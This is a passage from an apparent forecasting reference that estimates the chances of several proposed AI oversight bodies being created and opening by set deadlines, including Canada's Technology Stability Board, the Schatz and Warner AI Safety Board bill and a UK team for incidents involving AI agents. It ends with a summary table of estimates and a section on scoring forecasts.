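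There is no base rate for how often an exploratory call leads to a working institution, so the estimate needs two steps. The first is the chance that governments agree to create the body by the end of 2027, and 20 per cent seems generous but possible. The second is the chance that the body then opens. Half of the international AI bodies that governments announced have opened, and halving those odds from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2 because of American opposition gives a probability of about one in three. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 7 per cent.

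### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's proposal is more specific but still depends on other governments. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. On 22 September, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed the idea with G7 counterparts and that the body would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

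The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, is an encouraging precedent for speed. G20 leaders set it up in April 2009, during a financial crisis and without a treaty. But they were enlarging a forum that already had a secretariat in Basel, and both the United States and China took part. The board's recommendations do not legally bind its members, so a technology board on the same pattern could open quickly but could not force a company to hand over a model.

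Canada has sent mixed signals about how hard it will push. When reporters asked on 23 September whether the country was leading the effort, Solomon turned to domestic policy, The Canadian Press reported. In November Carney still called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

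These statements show that Canada still wants the board, but it remains at the same stage because it has no confirmed founding text, host or list of members. The United States is also due to chair the G7 in 2027, which makes it harder to set up the board through the G7.

A group of willing governments could go ahead anyway, perhaps by building on the existing network of safety institutes. A reasonable estimate is a one-in-three chance that at least five governments agree to create the board by the end of 2027 and, if they do, an even chance that it is operational a year later, which gives about 17 per cent overall. A reasonable estimate of the chance that the board tests an unreleased American model by the end of 2028 is below 5 per cent.

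This estimate and the one for the Finnish and Norwegian call are not independent, because one new organisation could satisfy both tests and American resistance could keep both from being met.

### The Paris declaration

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on 9 November. Four civil society groups and ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Meta were not on the published list.

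The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) contains firmer commitments than the September call, but of a different kind. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, "building on existing frameworks". They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave).

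A framework and a repository need no director or statute, so the base rates for institutions fit them poorly. A forecaster who read "a structured framework for cooperation" as a promise of a new agency would be predicting something the signatories hadn't proposed.

The repository is the easiest promise to check. Several signatories already publish evaluations, and a basic website would cost little. But the network of safety institutes took twenty months to produce its first formal guide, and companies may disagree about which findings are sensitive. The chance that the repository will be built by the end of 2027 seems somewhat below even.

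### An AI Safety Board in the US Commerce Department

Senators Schatz and Mark Warner introduced their bill on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day.

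Five days later Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the attempt didn't show how a majority would vote. As of 8 October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He was working on a rival bill with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Earlier that month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published six principles of her own (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance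 Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

The competing plans make it more likely that Congress will eventually pass some AI law, but less likely that the law will include this particular board. Even Warner has proposed more than one body. In July, his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) had proposed an AI Risk Board inside the standards agency NIST to develop evaluations and best practices. The Commerce Secretary would have had 90 days to establish the board, which would have had to meet within 120 days. Such deadlines help a body get set up once its bill passes, but don't make the bill more likely to pass.

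Support from both parties doesn't guarantee that an institution will be built either. Romney's bill for an AI Safety Review Office lapsed even though its sponsors were two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Timetables also slip. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Nearly three weeks later, Cruz was still working on his bill, though it may not have been the same one.

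Schatz told reporters that Congress should take up AI safety in the session between the election and the new year. But the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, and a reasonable estimate of its chance of passing by then is under 1 per cent. It is more useful to estimate the chance that any federal law creates a body with similar powers by the end of 2028, which the earlier calculation put at 16 per cent. If such a body has a one-in-three chance of opening in the time left after the law passes, the probability of a working board by the end of 2028 is about 5 per cent.

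### Britain's plan for AI agent incidents

In a statement to Parliament published on 12 October, Narayan promised that the British government would "establish a specialist capability" to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Later in the statement, Narayan made a weaker commitment, saying that the government was "taking the first steps" and developing its plans with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture and digital department and the AI Security Institute.

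The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), is more cautious still. It describes the work as looking at how the government should respond to such incidents, which "will require the development of new expertise and capabilities". Neither text gives the capability a name, head, budget or opening date. It could turn out to be a new team or a set of instructions for existing ones.

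By contrast, the statement's other new body, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, already has Lord Vallance as its chair and reports directly to the prime minister. Its existence is not evidence that the incident team exists too.

Ministers can create the team on their own, so the starting estimate is 72 per cent. Halving the odds because details are missing lowers the estimate to 57 per cent. The December 2027 deadline lowers it only a little, since most institutes of this kind opened within eight months. Secrecy lowers it more, to roughly even odds, because a team that works with the intelligence services might never publish anything.

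| Proposal | Test for a "yes" | Deadline | This reference's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | A new intergovernmental body with a mandate to set standards for advanced AI or verify compliance is operational | 31 December 2029 | 3–10% |
| Technology Stability Board | A board with at least five member governments, under this name or one that Canada presents as its successor, is operational; a renamed network counts only if it gains new staff or money | 31 December 2028 | 10–25% |
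| Paris declaration | A public repository that signatories present as the promised one holds evaluation material from at least three of them | 31 December 2027 | 30–50% |
| Schatz and Warner bill | The president signs it, or it otherwise becomes law | 3 January 2027 | Under 1% |
| Any similar US law | A federal law creates a new body that can set binding standards for developers of advanced AI | 31 December 2028 | 10–20% |
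| Body created by such a law | The body is operational | 31 December 2028 | 3–8% |
| UK agent-incident capability | A named team has a public head, staff, money and at least one published plan, exercise or incident report | 31 December 2027 | 40–60% |

The ranges show how far the central estimate could reasonably move with different judgements. They are not 95 per cent intervals, which would be much wider.

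### What the probability of opening leaves out

A proposed regulator may be useful even if it is unlikely to be built, because companies may behave better if they fear one. On the day Cruz blocked the Schatz and Warner bill, the White House released a voluntary commitment that Trump and the AI executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its technology safely, and said that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time".

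The pressure for a law may have helped produce that commitment, but the timing alone can't show it. The White House and the companies had other reasons to sign, including public alarm over the incidents. California is better evidence that a failed proposal can matter, because a senator whose first AI bill was vetoed got a narrower one enacted a year later.

A researcher studying such effects needs a question about company conduct, such as "Will OpenAI give the US government access to its next major model at least 45 days before release?" That question could resolve yes even without a Safety Board. To credit the proposal with the result, the researcher would also have to estimate what OpenAI would have done without it.

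A body can also open and achieve little, like the "zombies" in Julia Gray's study of international organisations, so it helps to forecast separately what it will do once open. If Britain's incident team has a 50 per cent chance of opening and, once open, a 40 per cent chance of publishing a report on a real incident by the end of 2028, the chance of such a report is 20 per cent.

The second figure is usually harder to estimate than the first because so few AI bodies have used their powers. That justifies giving a wide range, but it doesn't justify using the first figure instead.

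### Prices on forecasting platforms

Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold ask the public to estimate the probability of future events, including new laws and institutions. Their archives could show whether crowds discount announcements enough, but nobody appears to have compared the early forecasts for new AI oversight bodies with the outcomes.

Anyone collecting these forecasts will have to choose when to read each probability. A probability from the day before a question closes mostly reflects news that everyone has seen, while one from the week after the announcement shows how forecasters judged the promise. The collection would also have to include questions that expired with nothing built, or it would have the same survivorship bias as directories of institutes.

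Prices for unlikely events years away warrant extra caution because they can stay too high even when most traders know they are too high. A trader who thinks a 4 per cent price should be 1 per cent can earn very little by correcting it, and may have to tie up money until the deadline.

In a prediction market, the wording of the question can matter as much as the price. A market on whether the United States will "create an AI agency" might resolve yes if Congress gives the existing testing centre a basis in law, even though no new body would have opened.

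The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A lower score is better. If two of five announced bodies open, someone who gave every announcement a 100 per cent chance would score 0.60, while someone who gave each a 40 per cent chance would score 0.24. The seven estimates in the table can be scored the same way, beginning with the one for the Schatz and Warner bill on 3 January 2027.
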